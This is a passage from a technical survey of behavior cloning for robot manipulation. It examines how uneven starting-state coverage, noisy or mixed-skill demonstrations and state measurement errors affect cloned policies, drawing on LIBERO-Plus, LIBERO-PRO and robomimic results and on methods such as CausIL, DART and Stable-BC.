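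Different causes of poor coverage can give the same C\*. C\* would also be 10 if the starts were unchanged but the demonstrator took the right action only one time in ten in some state. More data eventually removes the harm from a changed mix of starts, but a clone of the unreliable demonstrator will keep choosing wrongly nine times out of ten in that state. Kumar and colleagues' general guarantee for cloning has to cover both cases, so it contains a term, (C\* − 1)H/2, that doesn't shrink as the data grow. With C\* = 10 and a horizon of 100, this term is 450, although the return in their setting is at most 1. The ratio bound is more informative here because it uses the fact that the expert makes no mistakes.

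### Starts that the demonstrations never reach

If the demonstrations never pass through a starting state, the ratio's denominator is zero and the bound no longer applies. Even a policy that matches the recordings perfectly could then do anything from that state, as with the cup at the far edge of the table.

Even unlimited demonstrations from the same starting states do not help, because they contain none of the missing states. A more flexible model does not help either, because it can represent many wrong behaviors in the new states as well as the right one, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them. The clone's behavior there depends on how its network generalizes, which in turn depends on its design, its earlier training and partly on chance.

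Suppose the cup is within a few centimeters of the same spot in every demonstration. "Move the gripper to the cup" and "move the gripper to that spot" then describe almost the same movements. If somebody moves the cup by 20 centimeters, a policy that learned to go to the cup works as well as before, but one that learned to go to the spot fails every time.

When positions vary continuously, the boundary between familiar and new starts is gradual. Suppose the demonstrated cup positions along one direction follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 centimeters. If the average position moves by 4 centimeters, starts at the new average become 7.4 times as likely as before. If it moves by 10 centimeters, they become about 270,000 times as likely. Starts that far from the original average have a nonzero probability in the training distribution, but a set of 50 demonstrations will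 almost never include one.

### New arm poses in LIBERO-Plus

Most of the recent measurements of changed starts come from *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually take a network trained on images and text and train it further on robot demonstrations, mostly by cloning. A common test is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks in four suites. The best VLAs succeed on it more than 95% of the time, but its test scenes are nearly copies of its training scenes.

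Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested LIBERO-trained policies after changing one aspect of the test episodes at a time. To change the arm's starting pose, they shifted its joint angles at random by 0.1 to 0.5, or about 6 to 29 degrees if these are radians, the usual unit. The other six changes were to the camera viewpoint, object layout, lighting, background, wording of the instruction and image noise. Some of the success rates were:

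| Policy | Standard LIBERO | New arm pose | New camera viewpoint | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.1% | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 6.6% | 15.8% | 79.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.2% | 59.7% | 85.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 43.7% | 16.8% | 68.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 50.3% | 4.3% | 59.1% |

Scores on standard tasks are a poor guide to how a policy handles a new arm pose. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, and UniVLA differ by one point on the standard tasks and by almost 44 points when the arm's pose is changed. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded less often under two changes at once than it would have if their effects were independent.

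Fei and colleagues then built a fixed benchmark of 10,030 tasks, 1,550 of them with new arm poses. On the new-pose tasks, OpenVLA-OFT scored 31.9% and π0 scored 6.0%, which are the figures to compare with later results. Extra training on more than 20,000 successful recordings from varied scenes raised the score of a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 55.6% to 92.8% on new camera viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% on new arm poses.

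Newer policies do much better on new arm poses, even without training on LIBERO-Plus recordings. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, tested ABot-M0, a VLA that solved 96.75% of standard LIBERO episodes. It succeeded on 942 of the 1,550 tasks with new arm poses, or 60.8%, its lowest score in the seven categories. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.4% on new arm poses, *PLaW-VLA* (2026) 73.5%, and *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) 75.7%. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) reports 76.6% for π0.5, the successor to π0, compared with 96.9% on the standard tasks.

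The best policies may now score well above this. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *CogACT2* that their policy succeeds on 94.6% of all LIBERO-Plus tasks, against 84.4% for π0.5. If every task counts equally, CogACT2 fails on about 540 of the 10,030. Even if every failure were on a task with a new arm pose, it would still succeed on about 65% of those tasks, and the true figure is probably much higher. Its training may be part of the reason, because Liang and colleagues generated extra examples with many more starting poses. They placed virtual robots in still photographs, with randomly chosen arm poses, and computed movements from there to objects in the scene.

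LIBERO-Plus allows one attempt per task, but with 1,550 tasks the sampling error in these numbers is only a little over one percentage point. A bigger problem is that its instructions can contain leftover text from file names, such as a code for the changed starting state. *ELMO* (2026) removes this text before testing. Where researchers leave it in, the garbled instructions may cause part of the measured drop.

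### Moved objects in LIBERO-PRO

Unlike a new arm pose, a moved object changes where the movement has to end. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shifted the objects in LIBERO scenes by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved by more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 did not fail completely until about 0.4. In the benchmark's scenes with rearranged objects, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes in the Goal suite, and the other two policies succeeded in none.

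*Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) repeated the test with π0.5 over 8,000 episodes. The policy succeeded 92.0% of the time with reworded instructions and 80.2% with objects that looked different, but only 22.2% when objects had swapped places. In the suite with the longest tasks, it succeeded 2.4% of the time after a swap.

Moved objects seem harder than new arm poses. Yang and colleagues tested the same trained policy on both benchmarks, and it scored 68.4% with new arm poses and 9.5% with swapped objects. *StellaVLA* (2026) gives a policy a demonstration of the task to use while acting, which raised success by 14.7 points with new arm poses but by only 0.1 with changed object layouts. The demonstration showed the right sequence of steps in both cases, but its path no longer led to the right place once the objects had moved.

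Scores for moved objects have improved too, though they are hard to compare across papers because π0.5's own score varies widely with its training and the test set-up. *PREM* (2026) adds a memory to π0.5 and raises its success rate from 25.7% to 43.1%. *Direct Action-Head Injection of A Grounded 3D Point* (2026) raises the score of another version of π0.5 from 47.0% to 72.2% by giving the target's 3D location to the part of the network that produces movements. CogACT2 averages 63.2% across four kinds of change in LIBERO-PRO. If it scores about 95% on reworded instructions and changed appearance, it averages only about 31% on moved objects and changed goals.

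### Do the policies memorize positions?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that VLAs largely replay memorized movements. They told a policy to put a bottle of salad dressing into a basket and then removed the bottle. The arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. The policy also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

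Fei and colleagues found a similar pattern. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene hardly affected several of their policies, but moving the target sharply lowered success. They infer that these policies rely on remembered positions instead of recognizing the target.

However, π0.5 can adjust its movement to what the cameras show, so pure replay is too simple an explanation. When Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) moved the target by 10 centimeters in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, π0.5 followed it. This is compatible with LIBERO-PRO, where π0.5 coped with shifts of up to about 0.4, if those distances are in meters. But when Chen and colleagues swapped two objects, the arm often went to whichever object now stood in the target's usual place. In nine tests they both swapped and shifted the objects, and the arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position every time.

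They think the instruction triggers a familiar kind of movement, which the policy then adjusts using the images. They compared 381 episodes with the demonstrations. In 69% of them, π0.5 followed a familiar behavior, either from the original task or from another one, and in 27% it did roughly what the changed task required. Only 4% broke down without any recognizable plan, so small errors building up to that kind of breakdown can't explain most of these failures.

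Chen and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by replacing the network's internal representation of the current scene and instruction with one from a different task. In 109 of 200 episodes, the arm ended up closer to the other task's object, which never happened in 200 control episodes, but it never completed the other task. The internal representation therefore influences where the arm goes, but the results don't establish that it stores whole movements.

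The training data make such behavior likely. In most LIBERO suites, the instruction alone identifies the task, and all the demonstrations for an instruction follow similar paths. A policy can fit them by linking each instruction to a path without learning how the path depends on the scene. More demonstrations of the same kind do not remove this shortcut, as in the example of the cup that is always near the same spot. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by increasing the share of the LIBERO demonstrations used for training from 25% to 100%. In every suite, success with swapped objects or changed goals stayed at least 34 points below success on the standard tasks.

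More varied starts helped in an experiment with a real robot arm. Chen and colleagues trained one policy on 400 demonstrations of a single table layout and another on 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts. The single-layout policy succeeded in all 40 trials with familiar positions but in only 3 of 40 with positions absent from both training sets. The four-layout policy succeeded in 37 of 40 trials with familiar positions and 30 of 40 with new ones. A training procedure that pairs demonstrations of the same instruction from different layouts raised its successes with new positions from 30 to 35.

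These new positions were outside the data for all the policies, so the ratio bound gave no guarantee for any of them. A policy can still succeed without one. Varying the layout ruled out the shortcut, because no single path fitted all four layouts, and the rule the policy learned instead also worked in most of the new positions.

A comparison in Liang and colleagues' paper supports the same conclusion. Fast-WAM, a policy built on a video-prediction model, learned the tasks of the simulated two-arm benchmark RoboTwin 2.0 from 50 demonstrations each in tidy, unvaried scenes. Its success rate was 77.8% in similar scenes and 1.9% in randomized ones. Adding 500 demonstrations per task from randomized scenes raised its success rate to about 92% in both. This is weaker evidence about starting states, because the second data set is eleven times as large and the randomization also changes the scenes'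 appearance.

### New images or new geometry

When the arm starts in a new pose, it needs a different path to the target, and the cameras record images unlike those in training. The arm appears in an unusual place, and the wrist camera has an unfamiliar view. If the policy fails, it may have misread the images, or it may have read them correctly and still produced the wrong movement. A success rate alone does not show which happened.

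LIBERO-Plus shows that a change in the images alone can cause a drop this large. Moving the camera leaves the arm and the objects where they were in training, so the movements from the demonstrations would still work. Yet π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8%, not far above its 6.6% with new arm poses. New lighting lowered it only to 79.6%, so the effect depends on how the image changes.

Without a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT did worse with new viewpoints and lighting but slightly better with new arm poses, at 43.7% compared with 37.2% with the camera. This would fit with an unfamiliar view from the wrist causing some of the failures, but a single pair of models is weak evidence.

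Other results suggest that recognizing the target is only part of the problem. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, built a policy with a separate input that marks the target object in the camera image. In their LIBERO tests, the simulator supplied this input, so the policy didn't have to find the object itself. New arm poses still reduced its success rate from 88.6% to 59.9%. But the policy also used ordinary camera images, so even this test doesn't isolate the effect of geometry.

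When objects are moved, locating the target seems to account for more of the difficulty. Training and testing π0.5 with the target's position as an extra input improved its result from 47.0% to 72.2%. With this information, the network could evidently produce suitable movements to many new positions.

Chen and colleagues ran into a related problem when they created extra training scenes by mirroring old ones from front to back. The mirrored scenes required different movements but looked much like the originals on camera. Training on both reduced success on the standard tasks in one suite from 94% to 24%. The policy recovered after the researchers also shifted the mirrored scenes to make the images more distinct. New starting positions in the data are therefore useful only if the policy's observations show which position it faces.

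When an experiment gives the policy exact coordinates instead of images, a failure from a new starting state can't come from an error in processing images. The same is true of the gridworld and AntMaze tests that researchers use to compare cloning with offline RL.

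## What noisy and suboptimal demonstrations do to a cloned policy

Demonstrations that cover every starting state can still be flawed. Hands tremble, sensors give wrong readings, and some people are worse at the task than others. The harm from a flaw depends largely on whether it cancels out when training combines many recordings.

### What cloning converges to

Suppose demonstrator i supplies a share w_i of all recorded steps, spends a share d_i(s) of those steps in state s, and takes action a there with probability π_i(a|s). With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing the negative log-likelihood leads to this policy:

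$$\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_i w_i\,d_i(s)}$$

The behavior policy, β, gives each action the share it has among all recordings of a given state. More recordings of the same people make the estimate of β more precise but don't change β itself. According to *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), the underlying problem is that training should use the actions people intended, but only the actions they took are available.

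How the robot uses β depends on the type of policy. A policy that samples its actions reproduces the share of each action, including mistakes. A policy trained on squared error outputs the average action. A deterministic policy that chooses from a finite list of actions always takes the most common one when training minimizes its mismatches with the expert, as Bo and Ghassami (2026) prove in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*.

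| Flaw in the recordings | What a clone learns from unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Random errors in the actions, zero on average | The right action if the policy averages; the errors too if it samples |
| Disturbed movements, with the correct action recorded | The right action, in a wider range of states |
| The same mistake every time | The mistake |
| Demonstrators of mixed skill | A blend of good and bad actions |
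| Several valid ways of doing the task | A choice among them, or an average that may fail |
| Errors in the recorded states | A good guess for the training conditions, possibly a bad one elsewhere |

### Random errors, consistent errors and disturbances

Suppose an operator's commands scatter randomly by about 10 millimeters and also land 3 millimeters too far left on average. If a policy averages n recordings of the same state, its expected squared error is

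$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where b is the consistent error and σ the size of the random one. With 4 recordings, the random part of the policy's error is typically 5 millimeters. It falls to 1 millimeter with 100 recordings and 0.1 with 10,000, but the gripper still lands 3 millimeters too far left.

In practice, networks average over similar states because the same state rarely appears twice in the training data. With little data, a flexible network can instead fit the individual errors in the demonstrations. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes cloning's difficulty with noisy demonstrations to this tendency to overfit.

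Random disturbances can even help if they affect a robot arm's movement but not the recorded action. A computer can add a little random noise to each of the expert's commands but record the command the expert intended. The arm then visits states off the usual path, and the recordings contain the right response to each. If the computer recorded the noisy commands instead, the states would be just as varied, but the action labels would contain random errors.

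*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* recommends training on both clean and disturbed demonstrations, because a clone can match every disturbed recording perfectly and still drift when nothing pushes it. In the paper's example, the next state is x + u and the expert always chooses u = −x, which returns the system to zero in one step. With random pushes, every later state in the recordings equals the latest push. In a system with many dimensions, such a push is almost never close to zero in all of them at once, so the recordings hardly cover zero, where the undisturbed expert stays.

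Demonstrators may not recognize their consistent errors as errors. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compared four policies on a pick-and-place task with a low-cost arm, and two of them often failed to start. The demonstrations began with an idle stretch before the arm moved. Removing this stretch fixed the problem for one policy, and the same cause is plausible for the other, according to the paper.

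A short pause can do a lot of damage, as a rough calculation shows. If the arm stays still for the first 20 steps of every recording, the camera images from those steps are nearly identical, so the data contain about 20 commands to stay still for every command to move from that starting state. A policy that takes the most common action never moves. One that samples from the recorded actions takes 21 steps on average to make its first move, and one that averages them starts at about 1/21 of normal speed. More demonstrations with the same pause would not change these results.

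### Two ways around an obstacle

Demonstrations can also conflict when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a mobile robot is driving toward a post. Half of the demonstrators steer fully left, recorded as −1, and half steer fully right, recorded as +1. If the policy outputs a single steering value m, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12(m+1)^2+\tfrac12(m-1)^2=m^2+1$$

The error is smallest at m = 0, so the trained policy drives straight into the post. Always steering right would avoid the post, but its error is 2, twice that of driving straight, so training would shift a policy that always steers right toward one that crashes. Doubling the number of demonstrations doesn't change this. If 60% of them steer right and 40% steer left, the average only moves to 0.2, which is probably still too little to clear the post.

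A policy that can represent two separate peaks avoids averaging them, but it also has to keep choosing the same one. If it samples a new direction at every step while the robot is still on the center line, some of the left and right turns cancel out. Once the robot has moved clearly to the left, the recordings from its new position contain only left turns, so the policy keeps choosing left.

The example assumes that nothing in the state predicts which way a demonstrator will go. If people went left whenever they started slightly left of center, the average action in almost every state would be correct. Demonstrations in robotics benchmarks may often be this predictable. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) measured how often standard simulated tasks offer several distinct actions for the same observation. It found that they rarely do, and that policies predicting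 a single action remained competitive. Conflicting actions do arise in some real tasks. For example, an arm can often put its gripper in the same place with quite different joint angles, and the angles in between may not work.

These results cast some doubt on the common explanation that diffusion and flow-matching policies succeed because they can represent several ways of doing a task. That ability may matter more when the data come from several people, as the robomimic results below suggest. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) describes the reasons for these policies' success in control as still opaque.

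### When good and careless demonstrators share the data

Suppose a robot has to tighten 50 screws on a panel, and the panel fails inspection if a single screw is loose. 70% of the demonstrators never make a mistake, and the other 30% stop too early on 20% of the screws, at random. Each demonstrator contributes the same number of demonstrations. A loose screw looks just like a tight one, so all the demonstrators pass through the same 50 states.

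A careless demonstrator finishes a panel without a mistake with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about one time in 70,000. Nearly all the successful demonstrations therefore come from the careful group, and the overall success rate is

$$0.7+0.3\times0.8^{50}\approx 70\%$$

At each screw, the pooled data contain the wrong action in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases. A clone without memory that samples from the pooled actions makes an independent choice at every screw, so it succeeds with probability

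$$0.94^{50}\approx 4.5\%$$

The clone and the demonstrators both leave an average of three loose screws per panel. In the demonstrations, these mistakes are concentrated in the careless group's panels, at about ten each, while the clone spreads them over nearly all panels. If the reward were based on tight screws instead of perfect panels, both would score 94%.

| Policy | Perfect panels |
|---|---|
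| The demonstrators as a group | 70% |
| Clone that samples, without memory | 4.5% |
| Clone that samples and remembers its earlier actions | 70% |
| Clone that always takes the most common action | 100% |

Memory helps because a demonstrator's past actions predict the next one. After ten tight screws in a row, there is about a 96% chance that the demonstrator is a careful one, so the chance of a mistake on the next screw falls from 6% to 0.9%. A clone that has learned this pattern behaves like one demonstrator throughout each panel, and like a careful one on 70% of panels. Foster and colleagues' guarantee does not cover the clone without memory, because no memoryless policy can reproduce the behavior of the whole group.

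Taking the most common action works here because the right action is in the majority at every screw. It would fail if most demonstrators made the same mistake. If 40% choose correctly and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong actions, the right action is still the most common, but if the other 60% all choose the same wrong action, the clone will copy that mistake every time. Pan, Lu and colleagues distinguish such structured errors from random ones in *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), and note that some earlier methods for mixed-skill data assume that bad demonstrators choose actions uniformly at random.

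Most importantly, the example assumes that careful and careless demonstrators visit the same states. If each recording ended at the first loose screw, careless demonstrators would drop out of the data as the task went on. The share of recorded actions that are wrong would fall from 6% at the first screw to 0.9% at the eleventh. A memoryless clone whose input identifies the next screw would then succeed in 70% of attempts, the same as the demonstrators.

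Suboptimal actions can also outnumber optimal ones in some states, even when most of the data is optimal. Pan and colleagues model each person's data as a mixture of an optimal and a suboptimal policy, each with its own state distribution. Suppose 70% of the recorded steps come from the optimal policy. It spends 1% of its time in states where the gripper has stopped short of the cup, while the suboptimal policy spends 10% of its time there. The robot needs to recover in these states, but only 0.7 × 0.01 / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10) = 19% of the actions recorded there come from the optimal policy.

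Slow demonstrators also gain influence because they produce more steps. In the screw example, if careless people took twice as long per panel, they would supply 46% of the recorded steps instead of 30%.

### What robomimic found in 2021

The standard test of these effects with human demonstrations is robomimic, introduced in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu et al., 2021). It uses recordings of people steering simulated robot arms. Six operators, grouped by experience into "better", "okay" and "worse" pairs, each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. In the Can task, the arm moves a can from one bin to another. The Square task takes more precision because the arm has to fit a square nut onto a rod.

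They compared ordinary cloning with a version that has memory, BC-RNN, which uses a recurrent neural network to take earlier observations into account. They also tested two offline RL methods of the time, Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ) and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which received a reward for completing the task. These are the success rates for policies that got exact object positions instead of images:

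| Training data | BC | BC-RNN | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, 100 "worse" | 56.7% | 92.0% | 29.3% | 4.0% |
| Can, 100 "better" | 83.3% | 99.3% | 62.0% | 20.7% |
| Square, 100 "worse" | 22.0% | 39.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Square, 100 "better" | 58.7% | 66.0% | 32.0% | 0.7% |
| Square, 100 "worse" and 100 "better" | 46.7% | 73.3% | 15.3% | 1.3% |

Adding the "worse" demonstrations for Square to the "better" ones lowered the success rate of ordinary cloning by 12 points but raised that of BC-RNN by 7. This fits the screw example, where memory lets a policy follow one demonstrator's style instead of blending them all. But that can't be the only reason memory helps, because it also helped with data from a single skilled operator, raising success from 17.3% to 71.3% on Transport, a long two-arm task. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people do not act on the current observation alone,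 so a policy without memory lacks some of the information they used.

However, when the researchers added the arm's velocities or joint measurements to the observations of policies that worked from exact positions, success rates fell by 49% to 88% in relative terms. They suspect the networks overfitted to information the tasks did not require. The problem resembles the reliance on past actions that Spencer and colleagues described.

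BC-RNN usually outputs a mixture of several Gaussian distributions, so it can represent more than one way to proceed. Replacing the mixture with a single predicted action significantly reduced success on the data from six operators, by a relative 58% on Transport. This suggests that conflicting actions matter more when several people supply the data.

Mandlekar and colleagues also asked one operator to record two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions in Can. The operator put the can in the correct bin in one and threw it outside the bin in the other. Only the offline RL methods received rewards that distinguished the two. Yet ordinary cloning succeeded 64.0% of the time and BC-RNN 70.0%, compared with 44.7% for BCQ and 6.0% for CQL. A perfect copy of the operator would succeed half the time. The clones may have exceeded this partly because the researchers reported each method's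 best result during training.

In the simplest task, lifting a cube, the offline RL method BCQ outperformed BC-RNN, 91.3% to 70.7%, when both learned from recordings produced by another RL program. The 2021 finding is therefore that cloning beat these particular offline RL methods on human data, which leaves open what rewards can add to noisy data in general.

### Slow demonstrators and mixed styles

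Five years later, Guo, Ren and colleagues used the same recordings in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) to measure how many "worse" demonstrations replace one "better" demonstration. They trained BC-RNN policies on sets of different sizes and compared how many demonstrations each group needed for the same success rate. In Square, the "worse" group needed 1.55 times as many, so about 62 "worse" demonstrations gave the same success rate as 40 "better" ones.

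That figure depends heavily on robomimic's time limit of 25 seconds. With 100 demonstrations, policies cloned from the "worse" group succeeded 35% of the time within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds, compared with 55% and 57% for the "better" group. With the longer limit, the "worse" group needed only 1.11 times as many demonstrations. Most of the gap in Square came from slowness, a consistent habit that the clones copied along with the task. In attempts with a single grasp, the clones of the "worse" operators took 1.95 times as long from grasp to success as the other clones, and the operators themselves had taken 1.74 times as long.

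Slowness explains much less of the gap in the Can task, where the "worse" group needed 1.88 times as many demonstrations within 25 seconds and still needed 1.61 times as many within 100 seconds.

In Square, mixing equal numbers of "better" and "worse" demonstrations meant that 13% more demonstrations were needed than the value of each group on its own would predict. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, policies trained on the mixed set succeeded in 47% of episodes, compared with 52% for policies trained only on "worse" demonstrations.

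The "worse" demonstrations were longer and supplied 66% of the training sequences in the mixed set, so Guo and colleagues tested whether this larger share caused the problem. They retrained the policies, sampling every demonstration equally often, and the extra harm remained, at 14%. This result is consistent with fast and slow operators issuing different commands in the same situation. Such conflicts can also occur without differences in skill. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on data from just one of the two "better" operators did better than policies trained on data from both. The measured difference would raise a success rate of 40% to about 55%.

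"Worse" demonstrations can still be useful. When Guo and colleagues added them to a "better" set of the same size, success rose in all four comparisons. In one, 40 additional "worse" demonstrations helped about as much as 18 additional "better" ones. However, a policy trained on a mixed set succeeds less often than one trained on a uniform set of the same total size.

Less practiced demonstrators can do much more damage. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, trained diffusion policies on robomimic and on Layman2, which contains the same two tasks recorded by 15 people without robotics expertise. Their movements include more trial and error. To see how much the weakest recordings hurt, the researchers also trained policies on only the better half according to the data's quality labels:

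| Data, with exact object positions | All demonstrations | Better half only |
|---|---|---|
| robomimic, Can | 91% | 100% |
| robomimic, Square | 87% | 85% |
| Layman2, Can | 31% | 71% |
| Layman2, Square | 44% | 73% |

Removing the weaker half of the data improved the policies in the Layman2 tasks but made no clear difference in robomimic's Square task. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of demonstrator skill, because the Layman2 policies also had more time per attempt, to match the longer recordings.

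Sojib and colleagues found similar harm with a large pretrained policy. Five older adults each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave with a real robot arm. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of π0.5 on each person's data and tested each copy 20 times. The average success rate was 15%. It rose to 38% when they used an automatic measure of smoothness to discard the roughest 40% of each person's demonstrations. Pretraining on large robot data sets evidently did not protect the policy from poor demonstrations of the new task.

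*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) describes another real-robot experiment, in which a small set of good demonstrations beat a large mixed one. Four operators recorded 195 demonstrations with a success rate of 60%, and a single expert recorded 50 with a success rate of 94%. Every method in the comparison did better with the expert's 50, including ordinary cloning and the reward-aware methods, so data quality still mattered when a method used rewards. The two sets differ in both the number of operators and their skill, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the gain.

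### Errors in the recorded states

A clone can also go wrong when every recorded action is right but the recorded state is not. Suppose a person watches the cup directly and moves the gripper to it, while a camera records the cup's position with a random error. The true positions vary around the center of the table with a standard deviation of 4 centimeters, and the camera's errors have a standard deviation of 2, both normally distributed. An extreme reading is then likely to overstate the true distance from the center. The best prediction of the person's movement is

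$$\frac{4^2}{4^2+2^2}\times\text{reading}=0.8\times\text{reading}$$

If the camera shows the cup 10 centimeters to the right, the clone reaches 8 centimeters to the right, which is correct on average for this camera. But with a perfect camera, the clone stops 2 centimeters short of a cup 10 centimeters away. More demonstrations with the old camera only help the clone estimate the factor of 0.8 more precisely.

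Bo and Ghassami study a related problem in which the expert relies on a quantity that the recordings contain only in noisy form. In one example, a doctor considers how ill a patient is, but the data contain vital signs and an imperfect lab reading. They compare cloning from vital signs alone with cloning that also uses the lab reading. Both methods can fail when conditions change, but for different reasons.

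For example, suppose that among patients with a certain pattern of vital signs, a doctor gives more treatment only to those who are severely ill. In the training hospital, 60% of patients with this pattern are severely ill, compared with 30% of all patients. A device gives a high reading for 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of the others. A clone that uses only vital signs gives more treatment to every patient with this pattern and agrees with the doctor 60% of the time. A clone that also uses the device gives more treatment when the reading is high and agrees 80% of the time. If another hospital's device gives reversed readings, the second clone's agreement falls to 20%. If vital signs no longer indicate severity, the first clone's agreement falls to 30%.

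Bo and Ghassami's method, CausIL, aims to make the policy depend less on such associations. It estimates what the doctor would do most often if patients from the whole population had this pattern of vital signs. In the example, only 30% of these patients would be severely ill, so the policy would not give more treatment.

The difficulty is that nobody recorded the severity. CausIL gets around this by comparing how the doctor's actions and the readings vary with the patient's previous vital signs. Among patients who now have the pattern, suppose the following:

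| Previous vital signs | High readings | More treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50% | 50% |
| Abnormal | 65% | 75% |

In the whole population, 38% of readings are high. The method looks for weights on the two rows that add up to 1 and reproduce this 38%. The solution is 1.8 for the first row and −0.8 for the second, because 1.8 × 50% − 0.8 × 65% = 38%. The same weights applied to the treatments give 1.8 × 50% − 0.8 × 75% = 30%, which is the right answer, although the calculation used neither the patients' severity nor the device's error rate. For more categories, the weights come from inverting a matrix:

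$$P(A^{(s)})=P_{A\mid Z,s}\,\left(P_{W\mid Z,s}\right)^{-1}P_W$$

Here A^(s) is the action the expert would take if the current state were s, Z is the previous state, and W is the noisy reading. The formula requires that the reading depend only on the hidden severity, and that the previous vital signs affect the doctor's action only through severity and the current vital signs. The previous vital signs and the reading must also carry enough information about severity for the inverse to exist.

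This stability has a price. In the training hospital, CausIL's target agrees with the doctor in only 40% of cases with this pattern, less than either clone. The advantage appears when conditions change enough:

| Conditions | Vital signs only | Vital signs and reading | CausIL's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Readings reversed | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Vital signs unrelated to severity | 30% | 80% | 70% |
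| Both changes | 30% | 20% | 70% |

Bo and Ghassami first tested CausIL in a simulation where each variable had four possible values, training on 100 to 1,000 examples. Cloning from the observed state alone got worse when they changed how that state related to the hidden quantity, and cloning that used the noisy measurement got worse when they changed the measurement's errors. CausIL's error stayed about the same in both cases.

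They then used hourly records of real intensive-care patients, with blood lactate, a sign of poor circulation, as the hidden quantity. The records contain no treatment decisions, so the researchers generated the doctor's actions with a fixed rule and simulated the noisy readings. CausIL again had lower errors than both clones after either kind of change. But the measurement test reversed the relation between readings and lactate, a far more drastic change than an ordinary difference in calibration. The other test used only patients in the top tenth for lactate who had spent at least 12 hours in intensive care. This changes how common severe illness is, which CausIL's target depends on, so the theory does not guarantee its good result there. Both tests measured agreement with the simulated doctor in recorded situations, not how patients would fare if the policy chose their treatment.

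## Making cloning more robust without rewards

CausIL copes with one kind of faulty recording without using rewards. Other methods try to cope with drift, uneven coverage and poor demonstrators without rewards by adding recordings, changing how much each one counts, or leaving some out. These methods all need other information in place of the reward, such as an expert who can still correct the robot or a few trusted demonstrations.

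### Disturbing the demonstrator

Some methods counter drift by pushing the robot off course while the expert is demonstrating and recording the corrections, as *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) describes. A well-known example is DART, introduced by Michael Laskey and colleagues in 2017, which adds random noise to the robot's movements but records the intended commands, as discussed earlier under noisy demonstrations. Unlike DAgger, DART never lets a partly trained policy control the robot.

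The noise has to be about the right size. If it is too small, the clone's own mistakes still carry it beyond the recorded states. If it is too large, the expert may be unable to finish the task. DART matches the noise to the errors of a policy trained on the data so far. For a single command, that means setting the variance of the noise to the policy's average squared error on the expert's actions:

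$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl(a_j-\mu_\theta(s_j)\bigr)^2$$

Unlike disturbing the expert during a demonstration, adding noise to the stored states afterward and keeping the old actions teaches the policy not to recover from deviations. Suppose a robot has to follow a line, x is its distance from the line in centimeters, and each command u changes x to x + u. The expert always halves the deviation, so u = −0.5x. Without disturbances, the expert stays at x = 0 and every recorded command is 0. If noise then changes a stored state to x = 2, the command stored with it is still 0. In a disturbed demonstration, the expert would respond to x = 2 with the correct command, −1.

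If each clone also makes a random error of about 1 centimeter per step, the one trained on noisy copies is typically 10 centimeters off the line after 100 steps, compared with 1.2 centimeters for the one trained on disturbed demonstrations. Pomerleau's shifted camera images avoided this problem because his software adjusted the steering along with the image. Noisy copies make sense when the noise represents sensor errors, because the robot is still on the line and the original action is still correct.

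Mehta and colleagues leave the data alone and change the training objective. They ask whether a small deviation z from a recorded state would grow or shrink under the policy. Close to that state, z changes at a rate of roughly Az, where the matrix A depends on both the policy and the physics. The deviation dies out if all the eigenvalues of A have negative real parts, so training adds a penalty for any that do not:

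$$L(\theta)=\sum_j\Bigl[\lVert a_j-\mu_\theta(s_j)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\operatorname{Re}\sigma_i(A)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here σ_i are the eigenvalues and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a robot that directly controls its velocity along one line, A is the slope of the policy. A slope of −0.5 pulls the robot back toward the recorded state, and a slope of +0.5 drives it away.

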